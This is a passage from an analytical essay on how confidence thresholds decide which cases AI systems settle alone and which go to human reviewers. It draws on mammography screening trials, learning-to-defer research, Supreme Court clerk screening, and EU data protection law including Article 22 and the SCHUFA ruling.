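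The mix of patients matters even more. In the studies reviewed in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, the share of films that software could handle alone ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The share depended mainly on whether the films came from screening the general population or from groups more likely to be ill. If a vendor tuned the threshold on healthy people, a hospital's radiologists could therefore get far more work than they expected.

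Both Danish studies were retrospective, so no patient went without a radiologist's report. RSNA quotes Plesner as saying that hospitals should first try one of the suggested thresholds on new patients.

### One radiologist or two

Swedish researchers tested a threshold in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women who came for breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. A radiologist therefore saw every case, and the threshold determined which ones got a second reading.

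Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the trial's final results. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group where every scan had two readers. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so healthy women were equally likely to get a false alarm. Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, occurred in 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could easily be chance, but the result was enough to show that the AI group did not do meaningfully worse by the trial's standard. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, had already reported that radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group and found 338 cancers there, compared with 262 in the other group.

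These results are good for the AI-supported process as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of the threshold. The radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk score, and the software marked suspicious areas on examinations that scored 8 or more. That help may account for some or all of the extra cancers detected. The trial also tested only one threshold.

An interim analysis of about 40,000 women in the AI group gives some idea of what other cutoffs would do. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, break down the cancers by risk score:

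| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Lowering the cutoff for a second reader from 10 to 8 would more than triple the number of double readings. Nobody knows how many more cancers that would find, because the 30 in the middle row are only those that a single radiologist caught. A bolder programme might leave scores 1 to 7 unread. That would eliminate about two-thirds of the readings in the AI group, but it would miss the six cancers that radiologists found there. Radiologists read about 5,000 of these mammograms for each cancer they find, and the trial can't establish whether that is worth their time.

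*Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* evaluates a cutoff of this kind in a sample of 13,896 examinations that the researchers had enriched with cancers. If radiologists skipped every examination that scored 1 to 5, they would read 54% fewer. They would miss 15 of the 949 cancers that screening had found, but 219 of the 568 women who had false alarms would have avoided them. The skipped group also contained 74 of the 305 interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught at screening and would no longer have a chance to catch.

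A software update can change which cases a threshold selects, even if the threshold stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two releases of a program that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older release gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. If a clinic sends every mammogram that scores 10 to two radiologists, installing the update would therefore change which women get a second reader.

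### CoDoC and thresholds that tie

In the Swedish trial, people chose the cutoff from what they knew about the scores. Google and DeepMind researchers built a system called CoDoC that learns the cutoff from data instead. The preprint *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the paper in July 2023. The researchers designed CoDoC to work with diagnostic software that a hospital has bought and cannot alter. It is a form of learning to defer that uses only the software's confidence score, and it estimates at which scores clinicians do better than the software.

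The developers also have to choose how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms. They tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. They report two settings for a version that referred cases to the standard British process of two readers and an arbitrator. The first setting caught 71.0% of cancers and correctly cleared 95.1% of healthy women, while the second caught 68.3% and cleared 96.9%. The first therefore found about 11 more cancers and called back about 460 more healthy women. With the second setting, CoDoC matched the standard process on cancers found, called back 41 women per 1,000 instead of 48, and cut the number of readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7.

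Data alone may not determine the cutoff. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that many cutoffs can do equally well on the past cases used for tuning, especially when few of those cases have the disease. In one American dataset, they had only 26 cancers to tune on. Cutoffs that do equally well on those 26 may still treat future patients differently. CoDoC smooths its estimates to produce a single range of scores for which cases are referred. Smoothing worked better than searching for the best cutoff when data were scarce and made almost no difference when they were plentiful.

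For some systems, the best threshold refers no cases to humans. The researchers also applied CoDoC to five commercial products that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from nearly 24,000 people in Bangladesh. It reduced unnecessary follow-up tests for three of the products but didn't help the two most accurate ones. To test whether a better rule would have helped, the researchers let the system refer cases from up to ten separate regions of scores and tuned those regions on the test cases themselves. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely improved on the software alone, because the radiologists were not better than these two products over any useful range of scores.

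### Who bears the change

Most of the figures so far are averages, and a threshold that improves the average can worsen results for a particular group. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) shows this with models that answer only when their confidence exceeds a threshold. The paper tests them on five collections of photographs, X-rays and text on which models were known to take shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, including those not yet diagnosed.

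As the researchers raised the threshold, average accuracy on the remaining cases rose in all five collections, but the worst-served group often gained less or lost accuracy. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next-worst, widening the gap between them from 12 points to 20. On photographs of celebrities, where the model had to identify hair colour and tended to rely on gender, accuracy for the worst-served group fell.

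The explanation lies in what a threshold removes. Jones and colleagues define a case's margin as the model's confidence in its answer, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. An answer that is barely better than a coin toss has a margin near zero. Raising the threshold τ removes cases from the middle, both right and wrong, and leaves the confident answers at either end. Accuracy on the cases that remain is

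A(τ) = P(margin ≥ τ) / [P(margin ≥ τ) + P(margin ≤ −τ)]

If most of a group's margins are positive, removing the least confident answers takes out a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones, so accuracy rises. But a shortcut that fails for a group produces wrong answers that are confident enough to pass the threshold. The paper proves that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, a group's accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if the model starts out right more than half the time on that group, and falls steadily if it starts out right less than half the time.

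A numerical example shows how the average can hide this. Suppose margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Nine in ten people are in a group with an average margin of 1, and the rest are in a group with an average margin of −0.25. The office sets the threshold at 1.

| Group | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy on unseen cases | Share referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 84% | 96% | 48% |
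| Smaller group | 40% | 32% | 67% |
| Everyone | 80% | 91% | 50% |

The office's overall accuracy rises by 11 points, but decisions on the smaller group's cases that no human sees are now wrong about two times in three. Someone checking the referral rates would find nothing alarming, because humans see a larger share of the smaller group's cases than of the larger group's.

Jones and colleagues measure only the cases that the machine keeps, and they leave the downsides of abstaining to later work. If reviewers get 5% of the referred cases wrong, referral lowers the overall error rate from 60% to 26% for the smaller group and from 16% to 5% for the larger one. The gap in percentage points narrows, but members of the smaller group go from being nearly four times as likely as members of the larger group to get a wrong answer to more than five times as likely. Most of the smaller group's remaining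 errors fall on the third of its members whose cases no person sees.

The celebrity photographs and the other collections came from earlier research on shortcuts, so the results show that thresholds can widen gaps but not how often they do. The medical studies are more reassuring. CoDoC had no information about age, but it referred more women over 70, for whom the software gave more false alarms than human readers did. It recovered much of the lost accuracy for these women but didn't surpass the readers. In the Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity with AI across age groups and levels of breast density. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without for women with extremely dense breasts, which make cancers harder to see. The trial did not collect data on race or ethnicity, so its results can't be broken down by those groups.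 Nash and colleagues mention studies of chest X-ray software that found lower sensitivity for ethnic minorities.

Jones and colleagues tested fixing the model before setting a threshold, by training it to minimise the error of whichever group was doing worst instead of the average error. These models began with similar accuracy for every group, and raising the threshold then helped the worst-served group about as much as a rule that ignored groups would have. The method requires group labels in the training data, which many organisations do not have or may not want to collect.

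### When a higher threshold stops helping

Groups are one reason confidence can mislead. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states more generally that accuracy on the cases a machine keeps never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no inversion zones. An inversion zone is a range of confidence scores in which the machine is right more often than it is at all higher scores taken together.

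The proof treats the accuracy of the cases above a low threshold as a weighted average of two parts: the slice between the low threshold and a higher one, and everything above the higher one. Raising the threshold discards the slice. Accuracy falls if the slice was more accurate than the remaining cases, and otherwise stays the same or rises. Doku admits that this amounts to requiring higher confidence to go with higher accuracy, and considers it more important to work out when this holds.

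Raising the threshold makes the machine more accurate on the cases it keeps when its uncertainty comes from a lack of data. Doku tested a model that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to types of care, and found no point at which raising the threshold lowered accuracy. At a threshold of 0.2, the model kept 84% of the cases and was right on 39% of them. At 0.4 it kept 23% and was right on 64%, and at 0.8 it kept 3% and was right on 93%. Moving the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 would take about 6,100 of the 10,000 cases away from the machine. A director who saw only the software's settings page would have little way of knowing that.

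Confidence is a poor guide when the world has changed since the model was trained. Doku trained a model on older film ratings and had it predict newer ones, using the number of past ratings as the measure of confidence. Dropping the least confident 10% of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but dropping 25% increased it to 1.035, which was worse than dropping none. The model had plenty of data on certain viewers and films, but the viewers' tastes had changed. The housing agency could have the same problem if the law changed how it treats overtime pay. The model might be most confident about salaried applicants, because it was trained on so many of them, and now be wrong about a good number.

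Resetting the threshold on recent data did not fix this. When Doku did so for successive blocks of ratings, the average error was slightly higher than with the old threshold, at 1.032 instead of 1.028. A new threshold cannot help much if the scores put the cases in the wrong order. Doku got better results by training five versions of the model and measuring confidence by how closely they agreed. Dropping the 25% of predictions with the most disagreement cut the error from 1.024 to 1.001. The evidence that confidence thresholds can fail when the data change comes mainly from this one set of film ratings, so we don't know how large the effect would be in a benefits office or a hospital.

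The theorem also covers only the cases the machine decides. In the five-band example, referring three bands instead of two raises the machine's accuracy from 98.5% to 99.25%, as the theorem predicts. An office that monitored only the machine would see this as progress, even though the office makes 400 more errors overall because its reviewers are less accurate than the model on the third band.

Doku recommends checking for inversions on data the model has not seen before using a threshold. The check takes little effort, but the model that judged hair colour could pass it on all the photographs together and still fail it on the worst-served group, because its average accuracy rose with the threshold. An office would have to repeat the check for each group it cares about, which it can do only for groups it has recorded.

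## Is choosing what people see the real decision?

The argument that setting the threshold is the consequential decision has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For an unseen case, the machine's answer is final.
2. The router determines which cases are unseen.
3. The threshold determines how many cases are unseen and which errors the organisation accepts among them.
4. Therefore, whoever sets the threshold shapes more outcomes than any reviewer does.

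### How far the premises hold

The machine's answer isn't quite final if people can appeal. Suppose half of the 2,400 wrong answers among the housing agency's unseen cases are refusals, and one in ten of the people wrongly refused appeals and wins. The agency then corrects 120 errors. The other 2,280 stand, because most people who were wrongly refused don't appeal, and nobody appeals a benefit they got by mistake. Through appeals, applicants also choose which cases people see, but this favours applicants who can spot a mistake and have time to contest it. Premise 1 is true if it means that the machine's answer stands unless someone challenges it.

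Premise 2 is true by definition, but the person who sets the threshold controls only part of the router. The model's scores rank the applicants, and the threshold sets where the list is cut. The applicant in undocumented hardship, for example, scored 0.05. The director can get her file to a caseworker by lowering the refusal cutoff below 0.05, but caseworkers then also get the files of everyone else who scored between the new cutoff and 0.10. To pick her out from the others, engineers would have to change the scores, for example by training the model on different data, so they share control over who gets seen.

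Premise 3 holds only for a given model and stream of applications, since a recession or a software update can change how many cases no human sees. The word "accepts" is also too strong. A director who trusts her model's average confidence of 97% has accepted 2,400 errors. If the model is overconfident and makes 4,800, she has caused the other 2,400 without accepting them. She may be at fault for not checking, but she did not weigh those errors and choose them.

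### Deciding how to decide

Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit (1998), in *Second-Order Decisions*, use "second-order decision" to mean choosing a strategy in advance that will make a whole class of decisions easier or less prone to error. A parent might adopt a rule, such as always buckling the children into the back seat. A legislature might delegate, for example by leaving groundwater pollution to an environmental agency. Setting a rule takes thought in advance and little afterwards, while delegating often takes little thought in advance and leaves the later work to someone else.

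A router combines these strategies. The housing agency applies something like a rule to the 80,000 unseen applications and delegates the other 20,000 to caseworkers, with the threshold separating the two groups. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit think that rational people try to minimise the burden of deciding plus the harm from errors, which is what Chow's rule does for a single case. They also defend tolerating some mistakes. American rules on disability benefits get a significant number of cases wrong, but there are so many claims that judging each one individually would cost too much. The housing director could defend her 2,400 errors in the same way.

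A learned model is an odd kind of rule, though, because the officials who adopt it fix the results in advance without knowing what most of them are. A legislator who votes for life imprisonment after three felonies knows what will happen to a person with three felonies. Officials who adopt a model are in this respect more like someone who delegates and has to worry about whether the delegate is any good. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit mention several ways to control a human delegate, such as limiting her to giving advice or letting her know that she could lose the power. An agency can use a model only for advice or stop using it, but the threat of replacement has no effect on how a model performs.

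This theory supports treating the choice of threshold as a real decision, one that has its own harmful consequences and can be made badly. But it gives no reason to think that this choice matters more than the decisions that follow. Raghu and colleagues come closer to that claim. They argue that automation includes a "meta-decision" about which instances of a task to automate, and that engineers have neglected it. They suggest that improving this choice might now raise performance more than improving the predictions would.

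But their claim is about accuracy, not about who holds power. They also want the algorithm to help make the meta-decision by estimating how well it would do on each case compared with a human. A person would still set the policy, but nobody would pick the individual cases.

### Power over the agenda

A theory of power from political science bears more directly on the conclusion. In 1961 Robert Dahl published a study of who got their way when the city of New Haven made decisions. He found that different groups prevailed on different issues and concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) and developed their position in *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963). They argued that researchers who look only at decisions overlook the power to keep matters from coming up for decision.

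They called this nondecision-making, the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures. One of their examples is a small town that researchers called Springdale, where the school administrators had serious grievances. The administrators knew that rural values dominated the town, that it settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few of its leaders were professionals like them. They kept quiet, so their grievances never came to a vote.

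A router can keep matters off an office's agenda in a similar way. Suppose a change in the law on overtime pay causes the housing model to refuse, with high confidence, salaried applicants who qualify. Caseworkers see none of those files, so nobody notices the pattern or takes it to the director, and the agency never considers how it should treat overtime.

The analogy is imperfect, because the school administrators knew their grievance and chose not to raise it, while the caseworkers don't know that anything is wrong. The router also changes the status quo, since the system grants or refuses 80,000 benefits. The system decides the individual cases, but whether it decides cases of that kind properly stays off the agenda.

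Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the complaint that nobody can observe a nondecision. They replied that a researcher can observe the issue that people have not raised, and the values and procedures that keep them from raising it. In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) found the idea suggestive but of little use for analysis. He objected, among other things, that it does not separate covert control from a general bias that nobody directs.

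Both difficulties are smaller for a router than for a town. The agency can log every score and every change to the threshold, and it can pay staff to read a random sample of unseen files. Its records might also help distinguish Debnam's two cases, covert control and undirected bias. If a director raised coverage soon after caseworkers began complaining about overtime refusals, that would look like covert control. If the refusals came from old training data nobody had thought to update, that would be undirected bias.

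### The clerks who screen Supreme Court petitions

The US Supreme Court has used people to route cases for more than fifty years. It received 3,856 filings in its 2024 Term and heard argument in 73 cases, according to its *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary* (2025). To review the petitions, seven of the nine justices pool their law clerks, the junior lawyers who assist them. SCOTUSblog's *SCOTUStoday for Tuesday, February 10* (2026) explains the procedure. One clerk reads each petition and writes a memo recommending whether to take the case. Other clerks, and perhaps their justices, review the memo. The case then goes on either a "discuss list" or a "dead list", and the Court turns away everything on the dead list without a discussion or vote by the justices. Any justice can move a case to the discuss list, and it takes four votes to hear one.

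Kenneth Starr, a former clerk who became solicitor general, complained that the justices had ceded too much power to their clerks. Palmer, in *The "Bermuda Triangle?"* (2001), tested this with the papers of Justice Lewis Powell. Among 296 cases that the Court agreed to hear in its 1984 and 1985 Terms, the clerk's memo recommended taking the case in 51% and turning it away in 24%. The justices were therefore quite willing to overrule a clerk who advised against a case. But Powell destroyed his records of the petitions the Court denied, so Palmer couldn't count how often the justices followed a clerk's advice to reject a good case. The housing agency has the same gap in its knowledge if it never audits unseen files.

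*Revisiting the Influence of Law Clerks on the U.S. Supreme Court's Agenda-Setting* (Black, Boyd and Bryan, 2014) used more data than earlier research but had a similar problem. It covered petitions from the 1986 to 1993 Terms, and SCOTUSblog reports that justices followed the clerk's recommendation in 75% of about 9,500 votes. All of these petitions had reached the discuss list, so the figure doesn't cover the dead list, where a clerk's influence might be greatest.

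Justices' agreement with clerks' recommendations is also weak evidence that the clerks influenced them. Palmer points out that clerks may be applying the justices' own criteria, such as whether the lower courts disagree about the law. Black and Boyd, in *The role of law clerks in the U.S. supreme court's agenda-setting process*, tried to account for this by controlling for how each justice was already inclined to vote. Black, Boyd and Bryan found that justices were more likely to follow a recommendation to take a case if it came from the clerk of an ideologically close colleague, which suggests that they weighed the advice rather than following it automatically.

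The clerks have a reason to recommend against taking cases. A clerk looks bad to the justices if the Court takes a case on her recommendation and later dismisses it as a mistake, but probably no one will notice if she recommends against a good petition. Some former clerks told the ABA Journal that it was better to be known for rarely recommending cases, and ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Report* cites legal scholars who think this may help explain why the Court hears fewer cases than it used to. The housing director has similar incentives. She hears about the caseworkers' backlog every week and almost never about errors in unseen files, so she will be tempted to raise coverage.

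Some justices have chosen not to rely on the pool alone. In the 1993 Term, John Paul Stevens was the only justice outside it. Samuel Alito left in 2008 without saying why. Neil Gorsuch, who had written memos for the pool as a clerk, declined to join it, the ABA Journal reports. Alito's and Gorsuch's clerks review every petition themselves, so each petition now gets up to three separate readings. Ruth Bader Ginsburg stayed in the pool but said she did her own homework whenever she thought a case might be worth taking. With thousands of petitions a year, though, she would often have relied on the memo to identify those cases.

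The pool restricts the justices less than the router restricts the housing agency's caseworkers, because a person reads every petition and any justice can bring one up for consideration. The caseworkers can't pull a file the router hasn't shown them. The agency could let them do that, or it could copy Alito and Gorsuch by adding a second, independently built router and referring any file that either router selects.

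### When the machine and the caseworker would agree

One objection to the argument is that a router chooses who decides a case but doesn't make the decision itself, so routing affects the outcome only when the machine and a caseworker would disagree. If both would refuse an application, sending it to the caseworker gives the applicant a chance to explain herself but doesn't change the result.

That is right, and it suggests counting the people whose outcomes change as well as comparing error rates. If the machine and a caseworker are each right 98% of the time but make their mistakes on different people, review doesn't reduce the number of errors, but choosing which cases get reviewed still determines who gets a wrong answer. In the five-band example, moving the threshold removed 600 errors but changed the outcome for 2,440 people.

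The same count can compare the director with her caseworkers. Suppose the housing agency has twenty caseworkers who each handle 1,000 of the 20,000 referred files, with the same mix of cases. Assume also that their mistakes are unrelated to one another's and to the machine's. The accuracy figures given earlier for the five kinds of application then imply the following:

| Change | Files that get a different decider | Outcomes that change |
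|---|---|---|
| The director raises the confidence cutoff from 90% to 95% | 20,000 | about 1,550 |
| An equally accurate newcomer replaces one caseworker | 1,000 | about 320 |
| Equally accurate newcomers replace all twenty | 20,000 | about 6,350 |

The director's change refers the 20,000 part-year tenancies to caseworkers. It alters nearly five times as many outcomes as replacing one caseworker does, which supports the conclusion, but only a quarter as many as replacing the whole staff. The argument therefore shows that the director has more influence than any one caseworker, but not that she has more than all of them together. Even the first result depends on the size of the office. If four caseworkers shared the 20,000 files, replacing one of them would alter about as many outcomes as the director's change does.

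The result also depends on what the director might have done instead. If her alternative to the 90% cutoff was no human review, her choice changed about 7,900 outcomes, more than replacing the whole staff would.

Assuming that mistakes are unrelated probably makes these numbers too high. Caseworkers in one office share training and habits, so a replacement would often repeat the original caseworker's mistakes. If engineers trained the model on the caseworkers' past decisions, it will have learned some of those mistakes too, so moving a file between a caseworker and the model will change less.

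### Who set the director's budget?

Another objection is that the argument applies even more strongly to people other than the director. When she chose her threshold, a finance ministry had already set her budget, engineers had trained the model on other people's data, and a legislature had passed the housing law she worked under. If shaping more outcomes makes hers the real decision, the ministry has a better claim than she does, and the legislature has a better claim than either. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit describe chains of this kind in government, where Congress hands a hard question to the president, who hands it to a commission.

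The best reply is that there is no single real decision. Several people can each have a large influence on the same outcome, and the ministry's influence doesn't cancel the director's. How much the director can change depends on what the earlier choices left open. A law that entitles people on low incomes to a housing benefit doesn't specify whether the system should refuse at 0.10 or at 0.02. With the law, the budget and the model fixed, the director may still be able to change who gets the benefit.

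Another reason to single out the threshold, rather than the law or the budget, is that it may be the last point at which a person's judgement affects an unseen case. Once the director has set it, no one makes any further choice about such a case unless the applicant appeals, whereas a caseworker still reviews each referred case.

Setting the threshold for human review may be the last choice without being the most important one, and sometimes it leaves little discretion. If an agency can afford only a certain number of reviews, that limit and the estimates of accuracy determine the threshold, so whoever set the budget made most of the decision. In other cases, the person with real discretion might be an engineer who tuned the referral weight or a vendor whose default nobody changed. An investigator would have to find out who could have set the threshold differently, because job titles won't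 show this.

### Influence and authority

The hardest objection to answer is that a decision belongs to the person who has the right to make it and must answer for it, however much someone else influenced the result. A law clerk might write a memo that persuades every justice, but the Court still denies the petition. Likewise, the director might affect more outcomes than any caseworker without deciding anyone's application.

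Bachrach and Baratz also distinguish power, influence and authority. In their terms, people respond to power because they fear a penalty, while influence changes what people do without such a threat. Authority exists when the person who complies believes the demand could be justified by reasons she accepts. If a police officer asks to come into your house, you probably let him in because you assume he has a good reason. If it turns out he has none and you still do as he says, he is relying on power.

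The objection uses "authority" in a slightly different sense, which concerns a person's office and accountability rather than how other people regard her. In either sense, though, someone can have a great deal of influence and no authority. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the example of programmers who turn a vague policy into software. They may have to fill the gaps with their own judgement, and so usurp the authority to define the policy. This counts as usurping only if having influence over a policy isn't enough to give them authority over it.

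So the objection is right that authority can't be inferred from influence, but the existing division of authority may still be flawed. The caseworkers have authority over the files they receive. This doesn't settle who has authority over the other 80,000. The agency might answer that the director does, because the law lets her set the threshold. Whether this gives her legal authority over those files is a separate question, and the European Union's highest court faced a related one about credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment. It is also unclear whether the right to set the threshold makes her answerable for each refusal that results from it.

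Formal authority can also become a way of avoiding blame. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit note that people often delegate to avoid blame. They cite the sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin, who defended independent courts partly because a king could then blame the judges for necessary but unpopular decisions. They also worry that a judge who hands certain powers to clerks may be abdicating her responsibility. Software can make this worse because, according to the textbook chapter, its decisions can seem to have been made by nobody. In the housing agency, the caseworkers can say they never saw the file, the engineers can say they only built the model, and the director can say she has never refused anyone.

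### What survives

The claim about influence holds in a form that an agency can test. For a given model, staff and set of applications, moving the threshold changes some number of outcomes, which the agency can estimate beforehand. It would give caseworkers a random sample of the files that would move between the machine and staff, hide the machine's answers, and count how often the caseworkers' answers differed. In the housing example, a sample of 1,000 part-year tenancies should produce about 78 disagreements. The agency could then be 95% confident that moving the threshold would change between roughly 1,200 and 1,900 outcomes. It could also compare the disagreement rate with how often two caseworkers disagree about the same file.

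The claim about authority is that whoever sets the threshold in doing so decides the cases no human sees, and must answer for them. Counting disagreements cannot establish this. A defender would have to show that this person had the right to set the threshold and understood its effects well enough to answer for them, and that answering for a rule means answering for what it does to each applicant.

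## When does the law treat the routing step as a decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) traces the rule to a 1995 directive and to a fear that full automation would damage human dignity and let officials abdicate responsibility.

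An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and sets safeguards. She can then give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

The wording suits a process that treats everyone alike, but it is harder to apply when a router gives only some people a human decision-maker.

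### The applicant who scored 0.07

Suppose the housing agency is in an EU country. Its system refused the applicant who scored 0.07, she lost a benefit, and no official read her file. Article 22 gives the right to each person, and no human took part in the decision about her. The agency would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that the process as a whole isn't solely automated because its caseworkers decide 20,000 applications a year.

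The agency therefore needs one of the exceptions. The contract exception doesn't fit a state benefit. Consent is doubtful, since someone who needs help with her rent can hardly refuse. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, similarly argue that borrowers cannot consent freely if refusing would put them at a disadvantage. The remaining exception is a law that authorises the automation and protects applicants.

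The agency probably needs such a law for its automatic grants as well. Palmiotto discusses two systems that automate only favourable answers. Under the rules for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation for visitors who don't need a visa, the system issues the authorisation unless its checks produce a hit. If they do, a national office handles the application manually. Norway's immigration directorate automates approvals of some family immigration and citizenship applications and leaves the rest to caseworkers. Palmiotto concludes that Article 22 covers both systems. A parallel EU directive on police data restricts automated decisions only if they have "adverse" legal effects, but Article 22 has no such limit.

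### Five complications

In *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), Reuben Binns and Michael Veale describe five complications of multi-stage decision processes. One is that an organisation can involve humans adequately in general and still automate the decision for some people. This can happen even if a caseworker signs every file. Suppose the housing agency scrapped its router and had caseworkers approve all 100,000 applications. They might spend fifteen minutes on each of the 40,000 harder files and five seconds on each of the 60,000 from people with a steady job and tenancy. An inspector would find a reasonable average of about six minutes per file, even though 60,000 applications had received almost no human review.

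It is also hard to say where the decision takes place. When the system refuses an application, the model calculates a score, the router compares it with 0.10 and another program prints a letter. If a company supplies the score and the agency does the rest, the location of the decision may determine who has to explain the refusal. Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, argued for a broad reading, under which even a recommendation to an official is a decision if it leads to a particular result for someone. They acknowledged the objection that the legislature presumably put "solely" in Article 22 for a reason, and that the word would mean little if every automated step before a human decision counted as a separate decision.

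It is also unclear whether an effect must happen or only be possible. Suppose software scans the records of 1,000 benefit recipients for signs of fraud and freezes five people's payments. If possible effects count, all 1,000 people were subject to a significant decision. If only actual effects count, five were, and the agency could not have known which five until it froze their money. But the GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decisions when they collect the data.

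An early automated step can also rule out an outcome before any person gets involved. If an employer's software cuts 500 job applications to 20 and lets a manager choose freely among those, she has no discretion over the other 480.

Finally, focusing on the last step can draw attention away from earlier steps that influence it without ruling anything out. Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, mentions software that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay for insurance. If an employee then sets the premium, a human has made the final decision and Article 22 may not apply, even though the estimate heavily influenced the premium.

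Binns and Veale doubted that courts or regulators could turn all this into clear, fair and consistent rules. Two years later, the EU's highest court had its first chance to interpret Article 22.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for its data on her and asked it to erase some she said was incorrect. The company told her her score was 85.96%, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), and described its methods in broad terms. It cited trade secrecy and would not say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

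OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, whether producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The Court of Justice ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that it is.

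The Court considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the term, and the Court read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA's software calculated the score automatically. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Here the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. Because the score played a "determining role" in whether someone got credit, the Court treated producing it as a decision in itself.

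The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ might have been unable to get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it would not have taken the decision, and the bank could not have given her one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The judges added that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can breach it even if the person affected never invokes it. This matters because an applicant may not know that nobody read her file.

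Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Boardman and Lölfing think some regulators have overstated its reach, because it covers only scores that the final decision-maker relies on heavily. In their experience, contracts with credit agencies usually tell lenders to consider other factors too, so they doubt the finding that refusals are almost automatic. Verfassungsblog points out that under the Court's test the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it and not when another does, yet the credit agency has to inform people before it knows how anyone will use their scores.

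### From a credit score to a router

After SCHUFA, an organisation can't safely defend an automated process by pointing to the human who signs off at the end. Suppose a caseworker sees that a referred applicant scored 0.15, and she refuses nearly everyone with a score that low. On the Court's reasoning, the score may be the decision even though she signed the letter. If her workload grew and she began to rely on the scores more, they could become decisions without any change to the software.

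The Court did not say how much reliance is enough. Agreement alone is poor evidence of reliance, as it is with the Supreme Court's law clerks. The housing model is correct for 98% of applicants with a steady job and tenancy, and caseworkers are correct for 98.5% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two will agree on about 97% of these applicants even if the caseworkers never see the model's score. To measure reliance, an investigator would have to compare the decisions caseworkers make when they can see the score with those they make when it is hidden.

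A router's referral also differs from a credit score. The score gives the bank a reason to refuse an applicant, while the referral only determines who decides the case and need not give the caseworker any information about the applicant.

Whether the choice of who decides plays a "determining role" depends on how often it changes the result. If their mistakes are unrelated, as assumed earlier, the machine and a caseworker would give different answers to about 8% of applicants with part-year tenancies and about 42% of those in household disputes. Both figures are far below the "almost all cases" in which a low SCHUFA score led to a refusal, so on this measure the router's choice isn't a decision for either group.

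An applicant's lawyer could reply that losing a human decision-maker is itself a significant effect, whatever the result. This fits the purpose of Article 22 and Binns's argument elsewhere that human judgement matters to individual justice. But applicants who are refused automatically don't need this argument, because the refusal is already an automated decision.

For them, whether the routing step counts as a decision mainly affects what the agency has to explain. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a customer could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach the result. Giving her the formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

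The applicant who scored 0.07 could use this ruling to ask what would have led the system to grant her the benefit. She might care more about what would have raised her score above 0.10, since a caseworker would then have read her file. It isn't settled whether a caseworker's review is a "result" that the agency has to explain. If it is, the agency would have to tell her about the threshold.

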